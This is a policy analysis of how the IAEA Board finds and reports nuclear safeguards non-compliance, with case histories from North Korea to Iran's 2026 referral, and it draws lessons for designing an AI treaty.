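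The NPT has no body of its own to rule on breaches. The IAEA rules only on breaches of a state's safeguards agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether these also breach the NPT. Carlson, in *Defining Noncompliance*, treats a breach of the agreement as a violation of the NPT's article on safeguards. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) argues that the NPT only obliges a state to conclude such an agreement, so breaching the agreement does not automatically breach the NPT. If an AI treaty put its inspection rules in separate agreements, a ruling that a state had broken those rules could likewise leave open whether it had broken the limit set by the treaty itself.

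### From an inspector's observation to a ruling

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty of 1957, contains the whole procedure:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, a council of 35 states.
3. The Board calls on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred".
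4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
5. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials. The agency may also suspend the state's membership rights, but that decision belongs to the General Conference of all member states, on the Board's recommendation. Only the Security Council can do more.

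An inspector who finds that the figures don't match first asks the plant operator or a local official to explain. If the explanation doesn't account for the mismatch, the matter goes to the deputy director general for safeguards, who gives the Director General a list of open discrepancies every month. Most have ordinary causes, such as broken equipment, but the staff have to use judgement about the rest. In North Korea, the first gap between the declared material and what inspectors found was 60 grams, and the agency normally counted a gap as a discrepancy only above 100 grams. The staff argued for some time before they told the Director General.

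The Statute requires the Director General to pass on the report, but Directors General have often tried to settle a case quietly first, by summoning an ambassador or flying to the capital. The Board's rules of procedure require them to report urgent facts but, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), largely let them decide what to report.

Since 2003 the staff have also not felt bound to use the word "non-compliance". They reported Libya's "breach of its obligation to comply", but called South Korea's failures "a matter of serious concern" and Egypt's "a matter of concern". Findlay approves, arguing that the staff keep their reputation for neutrality if they supply the evidence and leave governments responsible for the ruling. Carlson argues instead that inspectors should make their own view clear in their report, because the Statute gives them the duty of "determining whether there is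 compliance". That would make it harder for the Board to ignore an awkward conclusion, but it would also expose the inspectors to more pressure before they reached one.

### Seats and votes

Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members from the states most advanced in nuclear technology, so in practice the five permanent members of the Security Council always each hold a seat. The General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, elects the other 22 members for two-year terms and spreads them across regions.

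A finding of non-compliance needs a simple majority of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count. No state has a veto. The Board prefers consensus, which diplomats call the "Spirit of Vienna", but it has outvoted China and Russia. An AI council with the same voting rule could find the United States or China in breach, which would be impossible under MIRI's US–China draft.

The governors represent their governments and take instructions from them. If the accused state has a seat on the Board, it can vote on its own case, as Iraq did in 1991. If it has no seat, the model agreement lets it take part in the discussion. The accused state may not see all the evidence, however, because governments sometimes give the agency intelligence on condition that the agency doesn't share it.

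### A breach, or an inability to verify

The Board can reach a finding in two ways. It can establish that the state broke the agreement, for example by building a plant it did not declare. It can also conclude, under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, that inspectors cannot confirm that the state has kept all its nuclear material out of weapons. In the second case, the Board may make the same reports to the Security Council as for a proven breach.

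The negotiators of 1972 wanted the second route because they doubted that inspectors would ever catch a state in possession of a bomb. They thought a state close to exposure would be more likely to refuse inspectors access and dispute whether it had to let them in. According to a review of the negotiations by American participants, which Carlson (2022) draws on in *IAEA safeguards*, paragraph 19 was meant to let the Board act "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". Carlson concludes that the word "may" in the paragraph confirms a power, but does not allow the Board to find non-compliance without reporting it.

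Two conditions limit paragraph 19, which read literally would put almost any state at risk of an adverse finding, since nobody can prove that no material has ever gone missing. The Board must take account of how much assurance the existing inspections provide, and it must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Carlson adds a standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, under which the Board must have enough evidence to think diversion more likely than not. In his view, it may not infer a weapons purpose merely because the purpose is unknown. If the state refuses to cooperate, he considers a finding on diversion unnecessary, because the refusal is itself a serious breach.

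Inspectors may be unable to verify compliance even when no one has broken the rules. In 1981 the Director General told the Board that inspectors could no longer rule out diversion at one reactor in India and another in Pakistan. The inspection arrangements covered only particular plants and had not kept up with changes in the reactors' fuel supply. He stressed that he was not reporting a breach. Both governments accepted more safeguards, and the Board never had to rule. The same could easily happen under an AI treaty if a new type of chip stopped the monitoring equipment in an honest operator's data centre from working.

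Before it uses paragraph 19, the Board can demand under paragraph 18 any action it considers "essential and urgent" for verification, such as admitting a special inspection. The agency may request a special inspection when the information from the state and from routine inspections is not enough for it to do its job, and the inspection can cover places the state never declared. But inspectors need the state's agreement to enter. If the state refuses, the Board can formally demand access under paragraph 18, and a second refusal strengthens the case for a finding of non-compliance.

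### Why a state cannot appeal

Under paragraph 22 of the model agreement, either the agency or the state can take a dispute about what the agreement means or how it applies to an arbitration tribunal. Each side picks one arbitrator, those two choose a third, and any two of the three can give a binding decision. If one side fails to appoint its arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the president of the ICJ to do it, so the state cannot block the tribunal by refusing to appoint one.

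The arbitration paragraph excludes disputes about a finding under paragraph 19 or about Board action based on such a finding. A state could ask arbitrators whether it had to declare a particular laboratory, but not whether the Board was right that inspectors were unable to rule out diversion. It also cannot use a pending arbitration to delay an urgent demand, because paragraph 18 applies regardless.

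The exclusion keeps the procedure fast, which matters because a state that is building a bomb would benefit from two years of litigation. It also means that no independent person reviews the Board's most discretionary ruling, which 35 governments make by majority vote. The exclusion covers findings under paragraph 19 but does not mention findings that rest on Article XII.C alone, such as the 2011 finding against Syria. Syria could therefore have argued that arbitrators were free to decide whether it had broken the agreement, although the Board would probably have objected. No state is known to have used the arbitration clause.

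### The record

Apart from Iran, which the Board found non-compliant in 2005, seven states have come before it over serious breaches of NPT safeguards. The vote counts come from Findlay.

| State | Undeclared work | Decision | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | A secret nuclear weapons programme | Non-compliance | 31–1–3 |
| Romania, 1992 | Separation of about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 | Non-compliance, in a statement by the chair | No vote |
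| North Korea, 1993 | Earlier plutonium separation than it had admitted | Non-compliance | 28–2–4 |
| Libya, 2004 | Enrichment equipment and weapon designs | Non-compliance | No count recorded |
| South Korea, 2004 | Enrichment and plutonium experiments | No finding | No vote |
| Egypt, 2005 | Uranium and thorium experiments, undeclared imports | No finding | No vote |
| Syria, 2011 | A building that was "very likely a nuclear reactor" | Non-compliance | 17–6–11 |

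Support fell from one contested vote to the next, but the evidence also differed. Iraq's violation was beyond dispute in 1991, whereas the Syrian building no longer existed by the time inspectors arrived. The decline in support is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the Board was becoming more political.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and brought its safeguards agreement into force in April 1992, almost five years late. It declared a small amount of plutonium. Inspectors analysed it and found signs that North Korea had separated plutonium earlier than it claimed. They also suspected that two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex held waste from that work.

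The Director General, Hans Blix, proposed informal "visits" to the two sites and later asked for a special inspection, which North Korea refused. In February 1993 the Board saw American satellite images of the complex, the first time a member state had shared intelligence with it. North Korea's ambassador called the pictures fake. The Board unanimously declared access "essential and urgent", and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board made its finding on 1 April, under both Article XII.C and paragraph 19. Libya voted against and Syria abstained. The Board later considered cases against both countries.

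Up to this point the system had worked quickly. Inspectors found a discrepancy of a few dozen grams in one of the most closed countries, and the Board ruled within a year of the agreement's entry into force. The Security Council was slower. It first expressed concern, and in May it only "called upon" North Korea to comply, because China opposed anything stronger. In June 1994, after North Korea had unloaded the Yongbyon reactor's fuel and so prevented inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history, the Board suspended the agency's non-medical technical aid to the country. North Korea left the IAEA three days later.

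The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern reactors. The freeze held for about eight years, which was more than the Council had achieved. IAEA inspectors monitored it but could not resolve the original question about the missing plutonium. An international consortium was to withhold key reactor parts until the agency certified full compliance, which the agency was never able to do.

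The deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its final withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February, but the Council's members could not agree on a response. The Council first imposed sanctions on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear device and thirteen and a half years after the Board's first finding.

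By 2017 North Korea had carried out five more tests. Inspectors have had no access since April 2009, and the agency follows the programme through satellite images and public sources. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. This history supports the view in *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (Acton 2009), which placed the system's main weakness in enforcement and the difficulty of building a consensus in the Security Council. North Korea also shows that a state can respond to an accurate ruling by leaving the treaty. An AI treaty would face the same problem if it let an accused state withdraw and keep its chips.

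### Iraq and Syria

In Iraq the Security Council acted before the Board. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, it ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and gave the IAEA far wider inspection powers than the safeguards agreement did. In July the Board formally found Iraq in non-compliance, which the Council had already assumed. Inspectors then uncovered and dismantled the nuclear programme, and by 1997 Blix thought the Council could declare the nuclear work finished. The United States resisted because it did not want to strengthen the case for lifting sanctions.

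In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly on the false claim that its weapons programmes had continued. The Security Council ended the agency's special mandate in 2007 and lifted the remaining weapons-related sanctions in December 2010, but nobody formally ruled that Iraq was back in compliance. In 2009 the agency's legal adviser confirmed to American officials that the agency had no set procedure for closing a case. A state has less reason to cooperate if it has no way to be declared compliant again, and the MIRI drafts do not provide one either.

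The Syrian case began when Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007. The United States did not tell the agency until April 2008 that it believed the building had been a nuclear reactor. Syria cleared the site, put up a new building and let inspectors in once, in June 2008. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, which Syria attributed to Israeli bombs. Syria refused further visits.

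Several officials and Western governments wanted a special inspection. Mohamed ElBaradei, by then the Director General, saw no legal basis for one, although the uranium and Syria's refusals look like the situation the power exists for. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards, thought that if Syria had refused a special inspection, the Board would have had a much stronger case. The agency relied instead on satellite images, the samples, a photograph from a member state and the layout of the site. In May 2011 it reported its assessment that the building was very likely a reactor. One of its section heads, who did not work on Syria, disagreed on technical grounds. According to Findlay, the safeguards department heard him out and overruled him.

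In 2011 the Board found that Syria had broken its duty to declare the reactor. Only 17 of the 35 members voted for the resolution, so it would have failed if the Statute required a majority of all members. Russia argued that a reactor that no longer existed could not threaten international peace, and the Security Council did nothing. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave inspectors access. In 2025 the inspectors were still collecting facts, and the agency reported uranium particles at another of the suspected sites.

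### Four states that cooperated

Romania, Libya, South Korea and Egypt all helped the inspectors once their cases opened, yet the Board found only the first two non-compliant.

In 1992, Romania's new government reported its Communist predecessor's non-compliance and invited a special inspection. The chair of the Board noted the non-compliance and said that Romania had corrected it. He asked the Director General to inform the Security Council "for information purposes", and nothing further happened.

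Libya's offence was much more serious, because it had bought centrifuge equipment and weapon designs from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme. The Board found non-compliance in March 2004 and again reported the case to the Security Council for information only, while praising Libya for its corrections. The Council's president welcomed Libya's decision. The United States soon lifted sanctions, and in January 2008 Libya took a seat on the Security Council.

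South Korea disclosed in August 2004 that scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent, not far below weapons grade. Inspectors also confirmed undeclared work on plutonium in the early 1980s. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. In November the Board's chair called the failures "of serious concern" but gave three reasons for leniency: the quantities were not significant, nothing suggested that the experiments had continued, and South Korea was cooperating. The Board adopted no resolution and did not report the case to the Security Council.

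Agency staff discovered Egypt's omissions when they read Egyptian scientific papers. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, some enriched fuel rods, and experiments in which scientists irradiated uranium and thorium and then dissolved them. Egypt said it had misunderstood its duties for small research quantities. In 2005 the Board endorsed the Director General's report, again without finding non-compliance.

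Politics probably played some part in the difference. South Korea lobbied hard in Washington against being grouped with North Korea and Iran, and the American ambassador argued at the Board that its violation was not worth reporting. The finding against Romania, by contrast, embarrassed only a government that had already fallen. The amount of material cannot explain the difference, since Romania's 100 milligrams of plutonium was also trivial, and neither can cooperation, since Libya cooperated fully.

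### Should the Board have a choice?

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department when the South Korean and Egyptian cases arose, thinks both states were plainly non-compliant. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), he points out that South Korea had earlier taken steps that could be read as concealment. According to Findlay, it had turned down requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. Egypt's experiments with irradiated material ran from 1990 to 2003, so the Board could not dismiss them as long past. The amounts were not obviously harmless either, since the Board did not consider Iran's centrifuge tests trivial even though they used only 1.6 kilograms of uranium gas.

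He proposes that whenever the Director General sends the Board a special report on one country, the Board should treat it as a report of non-compliance unless the report explicitly states otherwise. He also wants the Board to reopen the South Korean and Egyptian cases, find non-compliance in both, and send the findings to the Security Council for information only. Libya's experience is his best evidence that a referral need not lead to punishment. He expects critics to object that staff would avoid special reports and hide bad news in their annual review, but he thinks staff would not risk their credibility by concealing what might turn out to be a weapons programme.

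John Carlson, who headed Australia's safeguards office, rejects this as too rigid. He argues that the Statute refers to non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred", so its drafters expected the Board to exercise judgement. If every failure counted, minor cases would fill the Security Council's agenda and the term would lose its force. He would reserve the term for breaches that are or could be significant for the spread of weapons, and ask whether there was a pattern, a link to a weapons programme, an intention to produce more material or obstruction of inspectors. In his assessment, Romania had planned a programme with possible weapons-related elements and South Korea and Egypt had not, which would explain the different results.

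These factors fit the record well, but Carlson drew up his assessment after the decisions. The Board did not give them as its reasons in 1992, when its chair mentioned only the breach and its correction. It never adopted them as a test, so their fit with the record cannot show that it was applying them. Carlson also records no obstruction by South Korea, which is hard to reconcile with the refused visits unless only conduct after the discovery counts.

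The two men's positions are closer than they first appear. Goldschmidt accepts that the Board need not make a formal finding if the circumstances do not warrant it, and Carlson accepts that its discretion needs limits. Both think the Board must report any finding it makes. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* makes the same point, citing Article XII.C, which says the Board "shall" report. Governments that do not want a case to reach the UN in New York therefore have a motive to avoid a finding. They can describe the same facts as a matter of concern, which does not trigger the duty to report.

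Goldschmidt's proposal deals with this better, because the Board could find a friendly country non-compliant without harming it. The practice of reporting cases for information only already separates the finding from its consequences. An AI council could use such reports when a company slightly exceeded a training limit by mistake, and reserve sanctions for a government that hid a training run. Carlson's worry about trivial cases would remain, but a threshold for reports could address much of it.

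Carlson would rather give the Board written guidelines, which Australia first suggested in 2004. Findlay doubts that any definition of "non-compliance" would hold up in the first ambiguous case, and prefers to leave both the staff and the Board flexible. The Board has so far had this flexibility because it has not defined the term, and Carlson was still asking it to do so in 2022.

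## Iran from the 2015 nuclear deal to the 2026 referral

The Board's most disputed case is Iran. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed a plant that Iran was secretly building to enrich uranium, which makes it usable as reactor fuel or, if enriched further, in a bomb. Inspectors then learned that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about 18 years. Britain, France and Germany held off a vote while they negotiated a freeze, but Iran resumed part of the work in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found Iran non-compliant by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but postponed reporting it to the Security Council. The Board voted to refer Iran on 4 February 2006, by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium and, when Iran refused, imposed four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010, with Russia and China voting for all four.

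### How the 2015 deal handled complaints

In July 2015 Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, including a 3.67 per cent cap on uranium enrichment, and the others agreed to lift sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and ended its own earlier sanctions, which could be reimposed at any time until 18 October 2025.

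The deal had its own procedure for complaints, separate from the IAEA's:

1. A participant that thought another was breaking the deal could complain to the Joint Commission, where all eight participants had a seat. The commission had 15 days to resolve the matter, unless everyone agreed to more.
2. Any participant that was still dissatisfied could take it to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days.
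3. Either side could also ask for an advisory board, alongside the ministers or instead of them. Each side appointed one member, and a third was independent. The board had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion.
4. The Joint Commission had up to five days to consider that opinion.
5. If the complainant was still not satisfied and considered the problem "significant non-performance", it could stop keeping its own promises, notify the Security Council, or both.
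6. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions came back automatically.

Without extensions, sanctions could return 65 days after the first complaint. Diplomats call the last step snapback.

A permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto sanctions, and Russia could have protected Iran that way indefinitely. Under snapback, the Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a permanent member that wants them back can veto the resolution. To protect Iran, Russia would have to get the resolution adopted, which takes nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France. The United States would hardly have given up the old sanctions in 2015 if Russia or China could have stopped it from restoring them.

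The drawback was that no neutral body ruled on the breach. IAEA inspectors supplied most of the facts, but the accuser decided whether those facts amounted to significant non-performance, and UN sanctions then returned without a further decision. The procedure was also lopsided. Iran could complain about the other parties, but snapback could hurt only Iran, whose own remedy was to stop complying.

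The deal had a different procedure for access to suspected sites. If Iran and the inspectors could not agree within 14 days, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, by consensus or by five votes out of eight. Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, the three European countries and the EU held five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not have blocked a visit even together. Under MIRI's US–China draft, the accused country could block a visit alone.

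The negotiators left open who would decide whether a snapback notice was valid. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had been reporting that Iran kept to the limits. In August 2020 it tried to trigger snapback anyway, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, two successive Council presidents took no action, and the UN Secretariat did not treat the sanctions as restored, so the notice failed in practice.

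### The finding of 12 June 2025

Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal and then exceeded them in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the wider inspection rules it had accepted under the deal. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further to weapons grade, around 90 per cent.

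The Board's new finding, however, mostly concerned older events. The Board had closed its file on Iran's past weapons research in December 2015. Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran in 2018, and from 2019 inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate.

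On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members did not vote. Its reasons are in the text of the resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025):

- Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency had concluded that they belonged to a structured secret programme that ran until the early 2000s.
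- From 2009 to 2018 Iran had kept unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad. It then moved things out, and inspectors did not know where they had gone.
- Some uranium from metal-making experiments in 1995–2000 was still missing from the accounts.
- Iran had cleaned up sites and given explanations that were not technically credible.
- Iran refused to apply a rule, modified Code 3.1, that requires a state to hand over the design of a new nuclear plant early, when it decides to build.

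The Board made findings by both of the routes open to it. It held that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 were non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute, and it found, under Iran's version of paragraph 19, that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted to weapons. It did not find that Iran had diverted any material or was building a bomb. In a third paragraph, the Board said that the doubts about the programme raised questions within the competence of the Security Council, but it did not send the report there. It would "address the timing and content" of that report later, as in 2005.

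### The strikes and the loss of access

Israel attacked Iran the next day. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan that day (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*), but they have never seen it. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but the uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived.

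Inspectors lost their access in two steps, and each side emphasizes a different one. When the strikes began, the agency stopped its work with Iran's agreement, and by the end of June it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. After that, inspectors needed permission from the government, which had decided not to treat access as routine.

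A second IAEA document entitled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Director General's September report, records that Iran proposed a new arrangement in August. The agency would apply separately for each inspection of an undamaged plant, and Iran would have up to a month after the two sides agreed terms to report on the damaged ones. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, answered that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but offered to discuss methods that took account of Iran's security. Inspectors returned to one site, the Bushehr power reactor, on 27 August. The agency aims to be able to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by then it had not seen Iran's stock for more than two months.

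### Snapback in 2025

Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council of significant non-performance by Iran on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so would expire. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, by nine votes to four with two abstentions, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later by the same vote. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, the sanctions that returned on 27 September included an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and an asset freeze.

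Iran, Russia and China regard all this as void. They argue that the Western states lost the right to use the deal's remedies by breaking it themselves. International law recognises that a state may forfeit rights under an agreement it refuses to honour. This argument is strong against the United States, which left the deal in 2018, but the United States did not file the notice. It is weaker against the Europeans, who stayed in, although Iran can point out that in 2023 they kept some sanctions that the deal required them to lift.

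Another objection is that the Europeans skipped steps. They opened the complaints procedure in January 2020, but Iran denies that they ever completed it, and nobody convened the advisory board. Whether the objection holds depends on which text governs. The deal required a complainant to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure, whereas Resolution 2231 requires only a notice from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance.

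Russia also maintains that Resolution 2231 and everything under it ended on 18 October 2025. In June 2026 its representative dismissed the Secretariat's view that sanctions were back as "erroneous and unlawful", according to a United Nations transcript. But by its own terms, the resolution does not expire if the old sanctions have already returned. Russia's argument therefore works only if the notice of August 2025 was invalid for some other reason.

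In both 2020 and 2025, support probably mattered more than the legal arguments. UN bodies ignored the American notice in 2020, which had almost no backers, but the Secretariat acted on the European notice in 2025, which had a majority behind it. Russia and China have refused to recognise the result, and no court can hear the dispute unless the states concerned consent.

### Fifteen months between finding and referral

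On 9 September 2025, during the 30-day countdown, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran declared it void after the sanctions returned. Even so, Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites by November (IAEA, 2025).

On 20 November the Board adopted another resolution by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions. It asked Grossi for regular reports on Iran's compliance with both the restored Security Council resolutions and its safeguards agreement, but again did not refer the case. Iran then formally terminated the Cairo agreement. In Davenport's account, Araghchi blamed the resolution, but the agency had already reported that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement.

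The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and this war lasted longer than the 12 days of the previous one. The Board postponed the referral again in March. On 10 June it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution in which it recalled the 2025 finding but made no new one. In the resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance in the past year and said it was ready to consider a referral. A week later Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding in Islamabad, but fighting resumed within weeks.

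From June to the end of August, the inspectors could not enter any declared nuclear facility in Iran, not even Bushehr. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Russia, China and Niger voted against. One member could not vote because of unpaid dues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. The Board asked Grossi to forward the new resolution, the resolutions from June 2025 and June 2026, and his latest report, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

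Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, had set out a legal defence before the vote in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026). He relied on two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one on events that make it impossible to perform a treaty and the other on a fundamental change of circumstances. He argued that no country can open sites that are under attack, and that the agency itself had left because it was too dangerous to stay. He also said that Article XII.C requires credible evidence of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even 'one gram'" of material.

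Iran was in real danger, but that defence covers only part of the case. In the week of the vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. Iran also has an obvious reason to worry that telling the agency where its uranium is would help somebody bomb it. But this cannot excuse Iran's failure to explain the uranium particles between 2019 and June 2025, before the first strike. Danger at Fordow or Natanz also doesn't make it impossible to write a report or to say where the Isfahan plant is. International judges very rarely accept these two pleas, and the ICJ rejected both when Hungary made them in the Danube dam case.

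The argument about diversion is based on a misreading of the finding, which rested on Iran's failure to cooperate and the agency's inability to rule out diversion, not on proof that Iran had diverted anything. Najafi also told the Board that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with Iran's law of July 2025.

The four sponsors of the resolution, the United States, Britain, France and Germany, replied that the agency saw no current technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away. Their statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), acknowledged that safety concerns had affected the inspectors' work. An American envoy added in New York that inspectors had worked throughout the war in Ukraine, "a worse and more constant war zone", according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear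 watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The comparison is limited, because Ukraine wanted the inspectors there and nobody was trying to destroy its nuclear industry because of what the inspectors might find.

### What the Security Council has done since

By early December 2026 the Council had met on Iran but adopted no measure in response to the referral. New sanctions would need a resolution, which either Russia or China could veto. On 10 September, the day after the referral, Russia's ambassador said his country would not allow sanctions on Tehran "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

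A week later Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended the mandate of the experts who monitor the restored sanctions. The draft received 11 votes in favour, with two abstentions. The experts had never started work. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates the Secretariat proposed in April, and that the sanctions committee had no chair. The committee had not met since its revival a year earlier.

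These vetoes show the limits of snapback. It restored the old prohibitions without a vote, and Britain still calls them binding on every UN member. But the Council has to reach a new agreement to appoint a committee chair and give experts a mandate. Drafters of an AI treaty who wanted an automatic penalty would also have to make the appointment and mandate of its monitors automatic.

Russia and China can't veto the Council's agenda, because a vote on it is procedural and needs only nine votes to pass. When they tried to prevent a meeting on 27 October, they lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (Anews, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). Grossi then gave his first briefing since the referral and said the agency still could not verify that there had been no diversion, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. Remote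 monitoring showed no sign that Iran was repairing the bombed plants, but he added that "nothing replaces access".

Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September, after the referral, but no other site has opened to them. The Board's action may not explain their return, because Iran had a practical reason to let them in. It wants to move spent fuel to a new store early next year, and the agency must first install equipment and verify the fuel.

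At the Board's November meeting in Vienna, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and again demanded that it let inspections resume, two months after they had taken the dispute to New York (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). On 2 December Iran wrote to the Secretary-General that the UN no longer had authority even to report on Resolution 2231, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

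### Did the finding give cover for force?

Before the Board voted in June 2026, Araghchi wrote to its members' foreign ministers, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. He reminded them that attacks had followed the previous June's resolution within 24 hours and asked whether the agency was again providing political cover.

The attack followed the finding, but there is good evidence that the finding did not cause it. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on 13 June 2025 that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had first planned to strike at the end of April. The 60 days that Donald Trump had given Iran to reach an agreement had also just run out, and a sixth round of US-Iranian talks was due on 15 June. The pattern did not recur in February 2026, when war began three months after the Board's latest resolution and more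 than six months before the referral.

The claim that the finding gave cover for the attack is subtler, since a ruling may make an attack easier to defend without causing it. The Board has no power to authorise force, and in the same resolution it supported a diplomatic solution and the talks then under way. When G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself on 16 June, their statement did not mention the finding. Trump has since claimed that Iran could have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks if the United States had not bombed it, which goes far beyond anything the Board decided. According to The Nation Thailand's *US clashes with China and Russia at UN over Iran nuclear issue* (2026), American intelligence assessments did not support the claim, and the IAEA had no credible evidence of a coordinated weapons programme.

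The agency has never accepted that its work justified an attack. Grossi told the Board on 13 June 2025 that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. He also cited resolutions of the agency's General Conference under which an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. In October 2025 he complained that people "say that we have said things we never said", according to Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons* (2025). The sponsors answer that the safeguards breaches were real and that Iran is responsible for remedying them.

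Still, Iran has a better point about who was judging it. The United States sponsored the finding and voted for it, then bombed Iran ten days later. In September 2026 it sponsored the referral while at war with Iran. A judge in that position would have to withdraw from the case, but the Board has no such rule. This makes the Board's decision much easier to dismiss, though it doesn't make the finding wrong, since 18 other governments voted for it and the inspectors' evidence was extensive. Iran used the link between the finding and the bombing to justify keeping inspectors out. No inspectorate can fully protect itself against being linked to an attack, because states can attack without its permission, as Israel did. MIRI's draft treaty, with its Protective Actions, would let a council member bomb a site and then vote on whether there was a breach.

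### Did the delay weaken the system?

The referral came 454 days after the finding, compared with 133 days in 2005–06. Pierre Goldschmidt and John Carlson disagree about when the Board should make a finding, but both hold that it must report every finding it makes. By that standard, the Board neglected its duty for well over a year. The Statute sets no deadline, so the Board can easily keep delaying a report and never make it.

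The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) sets out the sponsors' position as of September 2026. It calls the report a "mandatory obligation", lists the Board's postponements and concludes that patience "has not led to improved cooperation and compliance from Iran". It still defends the earlier delays as prudent, because each had given Iran another chance. Grossi kept reporting to the Board every quarter, but the governments decided whether to refer Iran, and the agency's staff had no say.

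It is hard to show that the delay changed what happened to Iran. A referral on 12 June 2025 would have reached the Security Council as the bombing began, and Russia and China could have vetoed any response. The old sanctions returned that September through snapback, which needed no referral, and from November the Council was receiving Grossi's reports. The Council acted in 2006 because its permanent members broadly agreed, and a faster referral would not have recreated that agreement.

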